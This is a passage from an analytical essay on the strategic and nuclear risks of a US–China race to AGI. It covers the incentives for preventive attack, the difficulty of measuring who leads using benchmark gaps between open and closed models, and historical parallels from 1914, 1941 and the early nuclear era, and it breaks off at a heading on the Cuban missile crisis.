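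A simpler calculation shows why small differences can matter. Suppose feedback adds 30 per cent to the gap each year while the spread of technology removes 50 per cent. A lead of 10 units then shrinks by 20 per cent a year, to about 3.3 after five years. If tighter security and chip controls cut the loss from the spread of technology to 10 per cent, the lead instead grows by 20 per cent a year, to about 25 units after five years.

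A leader just below such a threshold has much to gain from slowing its rival a little, by peaceful means or otherwise. The laggard also has a reason to hurry. RAND finds that the laggard gains much more by acting while the gap is still small than after the leader has gained momentum. The policies RAND discusses are peaceful, including research spending, supply chains and international coordination, but a government considering sabotage could reason the same way.

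### How durability decides which side is tempted

If a monopoly will be brief, the leader may be tempted to prolong it by force, while the laggard can wait for it to end. If it will last, the leader has no need to protect it by force, but the laggard fears having to live under it.

Suppose that both governments know how long a monopoly would last without interference, and that both look ten years ahead. Each year of monopoly harms the laggard 4 per cent as much as a nuclear war would, and benefits the leader by the same amount. The laggard could prevent half of those years by attacking before the monopoly begins. The leader could gain three more years, or whatever remains of the ten if that is less, by attacking just before the monopoly ends. As in the earlier example, attacking carries a penalty of 0.05 apart from the nuclear danger.

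| Length of monopoly | Laggard's critical risk | Leader's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Would not attack | 7% |
| 4 years | 3% | 7% |
| 6 years | 7% | 7% |
| 9 years | 13% | Would not attack |

With these invented numbers, the leader is more willing to risk nuclear escalation if the monopoly would last less than six years, and the laggard is more willing if it would last longer. If the leader's attack gained only two years instead of three, the threshold would fall to four years.

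The example treats every year of monopoly as equally valuable, which may be wrong. If the leader needed only one year to make its advantage permanent, the laggard would fear even a monopoly that everyone expected to be short, and the leader would have an exceptionally strong reason to secure that year. Near that one-year threshold, both states could be more willing to take risks than the table suggests.

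### Ultimatums and blockades

The leader could try to preserve its monopoly without firing first. It might demand that the laggard stop a training run or admit inspectors by a certain date, and threaten to attack if the laggard refused.

The laggard would find such a demand hard to accept. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI overlap so much that checking compliance with limits would require intrusive monitoring of a state's military and economic secrets. If the laggard let in its rival's inspectors, it could help them find its nuclear forces. It would also give up technology that might help it resist the next demand. If the laggard refused, the leader would have to attack or show that its threat was empty.

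Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let states make binding commitments, which could help both cooperation and coercive diplomacy. A leader that could bind itself to make no further demands would have a better chance of getting its first one accepted. But if it also bound itself to carry out its threat, neither side could easily stop the crisis after a refusal.

The leader might make wider demands, such as over trade or territory. Fearon's argument about mutual vulnerability implies that such demands would work only on matters the laggard considered less than vital. The leader might not discover that the laggard considered a matter vital until the laggard had put its nuclear forces on alert.

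The leader could apply slower pressure by cutting off the laggard's supplies. Export controls on chips count as ordinary peaceful competition, and according to Mazarr, the strategy that includes MAIM also calls for preventing the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips. A more anxious leader could press other countries to stop selling chip-making equipment, then use its navy to intercept shipments. The laggard would then have to submit or use force against the leader's ships, so the leader could start a military crisis without firing first.

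A blockade would do little to stop a laggard that was months from AGI, because the chips already in its data centres would keep working. A blockade therefore suits a leader that acts early. That leader would then face the trade-off in the table. The better its controls worked, the longer its monopoly would last and the more reason the laggard would have to attack.

### Deploying AI before it is ready

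A leader that cannot hold its rival back might try to use its advantage sooner. A mathematical model from RAND treats the decision to accelerate AGI development as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. A shrinking lead makes that trade-off worse because every month of testing uses up part of the lead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes another reason to rush, "benevolent preemption", where preemption means reaching AGI before a rival, not attacking that rival. A developer that considers its rival less careful may believe that finishing first would reduce the danger to everyone.

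For example, suppose the leader thinks its AGI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it rushes and 5 per cent if it takes its time, while its rival's would have a 20 per cent chance. If taking its time gives the rival an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk is half of 5 per cent plus half of 20 per cent, or 12.5 per cent, so rushing seems safer. But the rival may think the same about the leader, and if both rush, neither can count on finishing first, which is what made rushing look safe.

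Rushed deployment can increase nuclear risk if the AI helps detect attacks, choose targets or advise commanders. Rendall and colleagues warn that adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced AI systems, and that officials who do not recognise such limitations may rely too heavily on them in a crisis. A government that understood this danger and deployed the system anyway would be accepting nuclear risk to keep its lead, even if it had threatened nobody.

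### Moves against the rival's nuclear forces

The leader could also use AGI to track the laggard's submarines and mobile missiles or to build a better missile defence. Its government might regard these capabilities as insurance. If it could reduce the damage from retaliation, it would be freer to threaten the laggard or attack its AI programme.

In the earlier worked example, the leader's critical risk was 7.6 per cent. Halving its expected loss from a nuclear war would raise that to 15.2 per cent. But the laggard would probably respond by dispersing its missiles or preparing to launch them at the first warning. If those preparations raised the danger of a given strike from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, the leader would no longer be willing to order a strike it would have been willing to order before, and it would face a rival that was quicker to launch.

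Fearon doubts that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence, but accepts that better missile defence or targeting might lead to more nuclear arms racing and dangerous changes in how states control their weapons. The leader could therefore increase the risk of war by pursuing an advantage it would never achieve.

Protecting its own AI programme could have the same effect. Mueller notes that a defensive strategy can extend to destroying an adversary's offensive capabilities before the adversary uses or even develops them, at the risk of a major war. A leader worried about missile strikes on its data centres might attack the missiles first. The laggard would have little time to decide whether the attack was limited or the start of an attempt to disarm it.

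### Reasons for the leader to hold back

A leader that loses its monopoly on AGI may only become the laggard's equal. The later RAND paper, as Clark quotes it, says decision-makers might "roll the iron dice" if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without causing a general war. If a laggard reached AGI, that would not by itself put the leader at anyone's mercy. The leader would also have to fear being overtaken, perhaps because the laggard had more factories or could use AGI more effectively.

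The leader also has the more valuable AI industry to lose in retaliation. If the two states destroyed each other's industries, a third country might take the lead.

The leader's advantage gives it peaceful ways to stay ahead. It can use AGI to work on better AI, cybersecurity or chip factory design, and every month without a war gives it more time to do so. A government that expects this to succeed will not feel that it is declining. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that the United States leads China and all others in AI and "will continue to do so". Decision-makers who believed that would see little reason to risk a war over their lead, though they could be badly shaken if it suddenly narrowed.

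AGI could turn out to be less valuable than it seemed. RAND (2026) expects the value of AI to depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. It also distinguishes the race to develop AGI from the races to turn AI into military power and to adopt it across the economy. A leader could therefore use force to keep its monopoly on the best models and still lose the other two races.

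*Against racing to AGI* makes a related objection to seeing the race as winner-takes-all. Several of the catastrophic risks it considers, including misuse, would remain even if the first state to build AGI could make it do what its developers want. That state could still need its rival's cooperation to manage them.

Above all, the leader would be attacking a nuclear-armed state. As Delaney describes it, the argument for MAIM relies on the United States backing down rather than risking a world war if China sabotages its AI programme. The United States is still approaching superintelligence in that scenario, and a leader that already had it and could see its value might be less willing to back down.

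### Riding out the catch-up

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare for a dangerous transition instead of relying on winning the race or slowing it down. Their AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state can "ride out" a nuclear attack if enough of its forces survive to retaliate, so it has less reason to fire first on an uncertain warning.

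The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolved. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave decision-makers as many long-term options as possible.

The countermeasures probably matter more for a leader whose advantage is shrinking, because they reduce the harm that would follow if the laggard caught up and could make a rival with AGI tolerable. If they halved the leader's expected loss in the worked example, from 0.3 to 0.15, its critical risk would fall from 7.6 to 1.3 per cent.

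Hardening the leader's data centres makes the laggard less likely to attack them, but it does little to reduce the leader's own temptation to strike, which depends on how resilient the laggard's programme is. The later RAND paper recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. By this reasoning, the leader would be less tempted to strike if its rival followed the same advice. Few governments would want to help a rival do so, but they could refrain from undermining its efforts.

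Protection would be expensive, and Mueller points out that defenders have to bear most of the burden in advance, including the efficiency lost to tighter security and duplicate facilities. The governments that most want to reach AGI first might be the least likely to adopt this strategy, because they would be especially reluctant to accept the delay.

Some countermeasures could also alarm the laggard. A large missile defence system might threaten its nuclear deterrent, though better defences against drones or cyberattacks need not. To make the laggard's catch-up less dangerous, the leader would have to choose defences that protected its forces and industry without putting the laggard's second-strike capability in doubt.

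### When the leader would be willing to risk more

A leader is most likely to accept more nuclear risk than the laggard when its monopoly is valuable but temporary, and force could prolong it. Each of these conditions might not hold, for ordinary reasons.

| Condition | What could undo it |
|---|---|
| AGI has given the leader large military or economic advantages | The benefits arrive slowly, or accidents and misuse offset them |
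| The laggard is about to catch up and might then overtake the leader | The laggard would reach only rough equality |
| Security, chip controls and faster research no longer preserve the lead | Peaceful measures still buy enough time |
| An attack would delay the laggard for years, or long enough to make the lead permanent | The laggard has spare data centres and copies of its models |
| The leader expects to avoid or limit nuclear retaliation | The laggard's second-strike forces are clearly secure |

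If the laggard expects to get AGI soon through theft or its own research, it has a strong reason to avoid a war and keep working. The leader would then be the more willing side even if it accepted only a small risk, because the laggard would accept almost none.

The last condition in the table seems the hardest to meet, since the leader could not count on destroying the laggard's nuclear forces. But the leader's decision-makers might instead convince themselves that the laggard would not start a nuclear war over a data centre. They could find that easy to believe if they had already sabotaged the laggard several times without serious retaliation.

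## What happens when neither side knows who leads

Mueller stresses that each state acts on where it thinks it stands, and its decision-makers could be wrong about who is ahead, whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and how close a breakthrough is. Two governments in the same race could both conclude that they are losing, or both feel safe.

### Why the ranking is hard to read

A state can lead in one part of AI and trail in another. It may have the best models, the most computing power, the most businesses using AI, or the armed forces that use AI best. An article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited in Kreps and colleagues, describes five separate races between the United States and China.

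Two companies can look close together or far apart depending on which of these measures an analyst uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out nearly six months earlier. But Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took over ten times as much computing power as training Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.

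Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, says that governments can roughly estimate how much computing power their rivals have, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. He gives three reasons why even an exact count would not show who is ahead. One country may secretly control a data centre in another. The same chips can do many kinds of work, and outsiders struggle to verify which. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with the same chips.

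Outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use, so a comparison of public models will miss a much better system that a laboratory has not released. A rival's intelligence service would have to look for such a system in other ways, and might overlook a real one or believe in one that does not exist.

Even a good test can no longer separate the best models once they all score close to 100 per cent. Researchers then call the test saturated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on photos of furniture assembly. AI scores on it rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and a further rise less than half as large would bring them to the maximum.

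Military use is even harder to observe. Brundage expects armed forces to be slow to adopt AI because of procurement delays, caution and a preference for human control. A state with slightly worse models could therefore have more capable AI-enabled forces for a time, and its rival might not discover this until a crisis.

### What the latest measurements cover

Most recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now.

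In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the delay of about three months it measured in October 2025. Open models scored an average of 8 points lower on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a separate analysis in July 2026 that covered only cyber tasks. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, but was closer to Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer exercises in simulated computer networks. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models in AISI's internal tests.

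More recent measurements put the gap towards the upper end of AISI's range. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer model, trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months on an index of cyber capabilities.

| Source | Date | What it covers | Delay of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
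| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

None of these figures directly measures the gap between the United States and China. People use them to estimate it because the strongest closed models are American and many of the strongest open ones are Chinese. But Epoch AI's data also include open models from Google and OpenAI, and Chinese models Alibaba offers only as an online service. If a Chinese company stopped publishing its best model, the gap between open and closed models could grow while the gap between the two countries stayed the same.

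Some tests do compare Chinese and American models directly. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with other models in mathematics, software engineering and science. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by CAISI and AISI of a later Chinese model, which beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best American models at attacking software. These comparisons are closer to what a government would want to know, but they cover only released models.

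The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with a range of 155.4 to 165.8. The American model is probably better, but the ranges overlap.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the true delay would be nearly eight months. However, the post adds that some private testers run open models through outside companies, which may make those models perform worse than they should.

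Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, explains that CAISI and Epoch AI reach different results partly because they use different tests. It considers both sets of results incomplete because they rely on simple, standardised set-ups rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to use. A government could find credible figures to support whichever it wanted to believe, that it was ahead or that it was falling behind.

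### How both sides can fear decline, or neither

If American and Chinese officials treated closed AI models as a stand-in for the United States and open models as a stand-in for China, both could conclude that their own country was losing ground. An American official who read AISI's analysis might worry that open models' lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks had shrunk from between six and ten months to between four and seven. A Chinese official who read Epoch AI's analysis might worry that the overall lag had grown from three months to four.

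The two sides could even disagree about whether the gap is shrinking while looking at the same models, because a gap can shrink in months while growing in capability. Suppose the leader's best model improves by 1 point a month and the laggard is six months behind, so the gap is 6 points. Progress then speeds up to 2 points a month, and the laggard cuts its delay to four months. The gap is now 8 points. If the leader counts months, it sees that it has lost a third of its lead, while a laggard that counts points sees that it has fallen further behind.

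Under theories of preventive war, both states would then have a motive to act. Each might not understand why the other was alarmed, because a government that thinks it is losing its lead does not expect its rival to feel left behind. If the leader tightened its chip controls to protect what it saw as a shrinking lead, the laggard might think it was trying to make a growing lead permanent.

The same ambiguity can reassure both sides. American decision-makers might conclude from computing power and cyber skills that their lead was safe. Chinese decision-makers might conclude that time was on their side from how quickly their companies match each American model, or from the use of AI in their factories. Neither would then have a reason to take a nuclear risk, even if one of them was mistaken.

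That calm could end abruptly. A surprising test result or a stolen document might convince the mistaken side that it was years behind rather than months. Its fear would then rise much faster than the actual gap had changed, and it would have had no time to prepare a peaceful response.

### Hidden arming and mistaken attacks

In Fearon's model of the commitment problem, power shifts on its own and both states foresee the shift. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro instead consider a state that chooses whether to cause a power shift by investing in weapons and may be able to hide its choice.

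In the model, one state decides whether to make a costly military investment that will strengthen it later, and a second state decides whether to attack before the investment takes effect. If the second state can see exactly what the first is doing, the two stay at peace. The first state does not make an investment large enough to be worth a war, because doing so would provoke an attack.

Secrecy changes this because if the first state can hide its investment until the weapon is ready, it may be tempted to present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it cannot take a lack of proof as reassurance. But if it always attacked on suspicion, no state would gain by arming in secret, and if no state armed, there would be no reason to attack. As a result, states sometimes arm secretly, and their rivals sometimes attack without conclusive evidence.

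Debs and Monteiro's most surprising result is that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. An effective attack is worth launching even on weak suspicion. The threat of such an attack also deters most states from arming, so a larger share of the states under suspicion are innocent.

For example, suppose an attack becomes worthwhile once the attacker thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is secretly arming. If rivals in ambiguous cases armed more often than that, the attacker would always strike, and arming would no longer be worthwhile. If they armed less often, the attacker would never strike, and arming would be safe. Rivals therefore end up arming in 40 per cent of ambiguous cases, and 60 per cent of attacks are mistakes, because they hit a rival that was not arming. If better weapons made an attack worthwhile at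 a 10 per cent chance, 90 per cent of attacks would be mistakes.

States could easily suspect each other of running military AI projects and would struggle to rule it out, because a data centre training a military system can look much like one training a commercial product. But the model fits AI imperfectly. In the model, a credible threat of attack discourages the investment, whereas companies would keep building better AI for profit. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival is also much more dangerous, which should make an attacker demand stronger evidence.

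Sabotage fits this case better than war does. If the leader's AI made cyberattacks very effective and hard to trace, its government might use them against any project that looked suspicious. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, many of the targets would be harmless, and each mistaken attack could still lead to retaliation and escalation.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and United Nations inspectors were absent from the country between 1998 and late 2002. American officials could not be sure whether the programme had restarted. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, they were less willing to tolerate that uncertainty, and they expected to defeat Iraq quickly.

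The inspectors who returned in November 2002 found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Bush administration argued that it could not wait for conclusive proof, and the United States invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. In the model's terms, the United States attacked a state that was not arming because it expected an effective war and could not rule out a hidden weapon.

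The investigators also found that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe that he might still have weapons of mass destruction. A state in an AI race could face the same conflict between calming one rival and deterring another.

Scholars still disagree about how much the fear of Iraqi weapons contributed to the invasion. Some emphasise the wish to remove Saddam Hussein, or the way officials presented the intelligence. If those explanations are right, clearer information might not have prevented the war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The case is fairly good evidence that a powerful state will attack on ambiguous intelligence when it expects to win easily, but poor evidence that it would do the same to a nuclear-armed rival.

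### How sure a state would need to be

The critical risk formula can also show how strongly a state must believe in a coming breakthrough before it attacks. If q is the nuclear risk that the attack would add, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings, the state acts when its belief reaches:

**belief threshold = (k + q·N)/(s·L)**

With the invented values k = 0.05, q = 0.04, N = 1, s = 0.3 and L = 0.6, the threshold is (0.05 + 0.04)/(0.3 × 0.6), or 50 per cent. The state therefore attacks only if it thinks a breakthrough is at least as likely as not.

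Suppose its intelligence service first puts the chance of a rival breakthrough at 20 per cent, then notices a sign of one, such as a sudden rise in electricity use at the rival's data centre. The sign appears in 80 per cent of cases where a breakthrough is coming and 20 per cent of cases where it is not. Out of 100 cases, 20 involve a real breakthrough, and the sign appears in 16 of them. It also appears in 16 of the 80 cases without one. The state's estimate therefore rises to 16 out of 32, or 50 per cent. If it strikes whenever its estimate reaches the threshold, half of its strikes will hit a rival with no breakthrough.

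The service in this example is reasonably good, since it is right 80 per cent of the time both when there has been a breakthrough and when there has not. But real breakthroughs are uncommon, so its warnings are unreliable, and half of them are false alarms.

A more effective attack makes mistakes more common, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. If s doubles to 0.6, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. The state could then act on a much weaker sign that appears in 60 per cent of harmless cases. It would see this sign in 16 real cases and 48 harmless ones, so three-quarters of its strikes would be mistakes. A greater nuclear danger has the opposite effect. If s stays at 0.3 and q doubles to 0.08, the threshold rises to about 72 per cent, and the original sign is no longer enough to justify a strike.

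The leader and the laggard may not be equally good at reading such signs. A leader that already had AGI would know how it got there and what to look for in a rival's programme, though the laggard might take a different route. A laggard watching for the first breakthrough would have no earlier example to guide it, but it might have better spies. Brundage cites RAND research that found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably protecting themselves against sophisticated state hackers. If American companies' security stayed that weak, China might know more about American progress than the United States knew about China's.

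### Whether long uncertainty or fast progress is more dangerous

In her chapter of Kreps et al., the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone", is the most dangerous. She builds on Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst, and may decide that striking early is safer than falling behind.

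Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be harder to judge than nuclear weapons, because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in private data and code. Companies also do much of the work, and their plans may differ from their governments' plans.

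Kreps therefore thinks faster development could make the world more stable, as long as rivals can follow each other's progress. She also expects AGI to help, because it could simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. If both sides used similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Her argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments can observe test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of capability. A fast, secret race would shorten the period of uncertainty but could make each month of it more frightening. She acknowledges that partly finished AGI systems, developed in secret and without common standards, could add to the confusion.

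Brundage considers speed dangerous in itself. The Cold War rivals had years to develop the ideas, negotiations and military contacts that helped stabilise their relationship, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might then strike on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though most such attacks would be preventive.

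He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to one another so quickly that fighting escalates before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the 2010 stock market crash, when trading programs drove prices down within minutes. Faster development would leave less time to set up the hotlines and rules that might stop such escalation.

The two disagree partly because they expect different timetables. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertainty she worries about would last decades. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, the uncertain period is already short, so shortening it would do little good.

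The total risk of war depends on how long the uncertainty lasts and how high the risk is each year. To use invented numbers, a slow race with twenty years of uncertainty and a 0.2 per cent annual risk of war has a total risk of about 4 per cent. A fast race with two years of uncertainty and a 3 per cent annual risk has a total of about 6 per cent. If secrecy raised the annual risk in the slow race to 0.5 per cent, its total would be almost 10 per cent, and the fast race would be safer.

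Cold War evidence does not settle the matter. The superpowers learned more about each other after 1962, but they also built nuclear forces that could better survive an attack. Those forces may explain their later restraint better than the added knowledge does.

Doubt can also make states more cautious. A decision-maker who is unsure whether a breakthrough is coming has good reason not to start a war over it. This is consistent with the experiments that Levy cites, in which people gambled most readily when they saw a loss as certain.

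Which effect is stronger depends on whether a state's starting belief is above or below its threshold. In the worked example, the state begins at 20 per cent and needs 50 per cent, so it does not attack unless new evidence alarms it. Another state might have the same starting belief but stand to lose 0.9 from the breakthrough and expect an attack to avert 60 per cent of that loss. Its threshold would be about 17 per cent, so it would attack unless new evidence reassured it. Kreps's argument fits the second state better than the first.

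### Whether transparency calms a rival or confirms its fear

Better information would affect these two states very differently. The table shows what each would do in 100 cases, 20 of which involve a real breakthrough, assuming that transparency does not change what the rival builds.

| What the state can see | State with a 50% threshold | State with a 17% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No strikes | 100 strikes, 80 of them mistaken |
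| The original sign | 32 strikes, 16 mistaken | 32 strikes, 16 mistaken |
| A clearer sign, with false alarms in 5% of harmless cases | 20 strikes, 4 mistaken | 20 strikes, 4 mistaken |
| The truth | 20 strikes, none mistaken | 20 strikes, none mistaken |

Every improvement in information prevents mistaken attacks when the state is the more fearful one. For the more cautious state, a little information is worse than none, and even perfect information leads to 20 attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Transparency removes mistakes, but it cannot reassure a state whose fears about its rival are correct.

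In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that knows its rival can see everything chooses not to arm, so the rival has nothing to attack. Transparency could have the same effect on AI if each government were able to stop a dangerous project on its own side and believed the other would attack if it did not. If a government could not control its companies or did not believe the threat, the project would continue even though the rival could see it.

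What a state reveals therefore matters as much as how much it reveals. A leader would probably confirm its rival's fear by showing it a model on the verge of improving itself, but might calm that fear by showing how slowly AI was changing its own armed forces. A laggard could reassure the leader by showing that it was still years behind, but admitting weakness might also invite pressure.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which competing teams decide how many safety precautions to take. In that model, the danger of an AI disaster increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The model covers accidents rather than war, so it does not show that transparency would raise nuclear risk, but it is another reason not to assume that openness always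 helps.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. They conclude that countries will keep having reasons to accelerate until they can coordinate using shared knowledge of the global risks. Sharing evidence of these risks could be safer than sharing evidence of who is ahead, because it gives both states a reason to slow down without either learning that it is losing.

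Governments also have reasons to keep secrets. Kreps describes transparency as a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may put itself at a disadvantage. She thinks democracies may see some value in open testing, while China might prefer secrecy if it expected to gain an advantage. Some capabilities also lose their value once revealed. If a state proved it could break into its rival's military networks, the rival would fix the weakness.

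States can disclose some information while keeping the rest secret. Brundage suggests giving notice before releasing major models, exchanging visits between research sites, and developing audits that check a specific promise without exposing other secrets. He expects governments to accept such audits more readily if the audits reveal less unrelated information. Kreps also favours small steps that each side can verify, such as tracking chips and electricity use.

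Partial measures would work best if they addressed what the other side feared most. Electricity use could show that a large training run was under way, but not what the finished model could do, so on its own it might produce the kind of ambiguous sign in the example. An audit showing that the run would stop at an agreed size would be more reassuring. The editors of Kreps and colleagues' work add that competition may make states less willing to be transparent. If so, the lagging side would be least able to get such an audit when the leader seemed close to a breakthrough.

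## What past power shifts and crisis games show

No state has gone to war over AGI, so evidence about which side would take the greater risk has to come from past power shifts and from games in which players act out a crisis. Historians know how the past cases ended and can often read what decision-makers told each other in private, but many of those cases predate nuclear weapons. A game can simulate an AI race between nuclear powers, but its players know that their choices won't kill anyone.

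The states in the following four cases held different positions when they had to decide.

| Case | Position | Decline it feared | What it risked | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Strongest army in Europe | Russia's new army and railways, due by 1917 | War with Russia, France and perhaps Britain | Backed Austria and went to war |
| Japan, 1941 | Much weaker than the United States | Running out of oil and falling further behind at sea | War with a country it could not conquer | Attacked |
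| United States, 1945–54 | Sole nuclear power until 1949, then far ahead | A Soviet bomb, then a large Soviet arsenal | Little, because it did not strike | Armed itself and found allies |
| United States, 1962 | Far ahead in nuclear weapons | Soviet missiles in Cuba | War with the Soviet Union | Blockaded Cuba, then made a deal |

### Germany in 1914

German commanders thought that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought without France, but Levy explains that they were afraid of fighting both together. Russia was due to finish reforming its army and modernising its railways by 1917, and after that Germany might lose a war on two fronts. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia could bring its full army to the border, so faster Russian trains threatened the plan.

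Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, urged his government in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war soon. In June a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne. Germany promised to support Austria against Serbia even if Russia intervened, then let Russia mobilise first so Russia would look like the aggressor. The war killed about two million German soldiers and ended Germany's monarchy.

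Copeland argues that Germany, a strong but declining state, started a major war on purpose. Many historians disagree. Some spread the blame across several governments. Others think the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped for a short war in the Balkans but accepted the risk of a European one because he thought Germany would do better in 1914 than in 1917. If the second group is right, the case is a closer match for nuclear escalation, because he risked a catastrophe without intending to cause one.

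Russia's behaviour is harder to explain. As the rising state, it should have avoided a fight until its army was ready, but it confronted Germany. Levy asks whether one side misjudged the trend, whether the two sides were looking at different kinds of military power, or whether domestic politics mattered more. Whatever the reason, a laggard that was catching up in AI might also be less patient than the theory predicts.

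### Japan in 1941

Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the oil. The Japanese navy had enough fuel for perhaps two years. Meanwhile, American shipyards were building a fleet that Japan could never match.

Japanese planners hoped to negotiate peace with the United States and did not expect to conquer it. They meant to cripple its Pacific fleet, seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and hold a fortified ring of islands until the Americans grew tired of fighting. The alternative was to accept American demands to withdraw from China.

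Weak states rarely attack strong ones that are pulling further ahead, but Levy calls Japan an important exception. He sees it as a good example of leaders taking a great risk because they expected a bleak future and had fewer opportunities each month. Copeland traces the Japanese leaders' fear to the Depression, when restrictive trade policies threatened Japan's access to raw materials. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the decision to attack was rational, though it is usually seen as a kind of madness.

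Japan's decline was partly its own doing, however. It could probably have regained access to American oil by giving up its conquests in China. Its leaders considered that intolerable, so their ambitions as well as their fears helped to trap them.

Among these cases, Japan is the best evidence that a laggard can be the more dangerous side. An embargo meant to restrain it instead gave it a reason to attack before its oil ran out. Chip controls could have a similar effect on China, but probably a weaker one, because chips aren't used up the way oil is. Japan also faced an enemy without nuclear weapons, so its planners could imagine their country surviving a defeat. That would be much harder for a government contemplating a nuclear exchange.

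### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This is the closest precedent for an AGI monopoly. The American government had a revolutionary technology and good reason to think that a hostile rival would soon have it too, but it did not attack.

Some Americans wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the idea. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear sites if ordered to.

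The American government had practical reasons for restraint. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, too few to be sure of stopping the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. It also thought it had more time, because in the summer of 1949 its intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most likely year for a first Soviet bomb. The monopoly therefore ended before most officials believed it was in danger.

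Public opinion was another obstacle. Levy cites Bernard Brodie's view that Americans would support really bold action only out of great anger or great fright, and that a sudden rise in an enemy's capability would not frighten them enough. Levy adds that American attitudes to preventive war have changed over time. A president in an AI race therefore could not assume the public would react as it did in 1950.

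In a 1988 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, senior American officials worried a great deal about losing their superiority, and some took preventive war seriously in private. Dwight Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether a duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. By the end of 1954, his administration had formally ruled out preventive war.

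This counts against the view that a state is most likely to fight to preserve a monopoly. But the United States had a peaceful alternative that an AI leader might lack. It built hydrogen bombs and enlarged its arsenal more than fivefold between 1950 and 1954, so it stayed ahead for years after the Soviet test. If American officials had expected the Soviet Union to overtake them within months, they might have judged the risk differently.

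### The Cuban missile crisis

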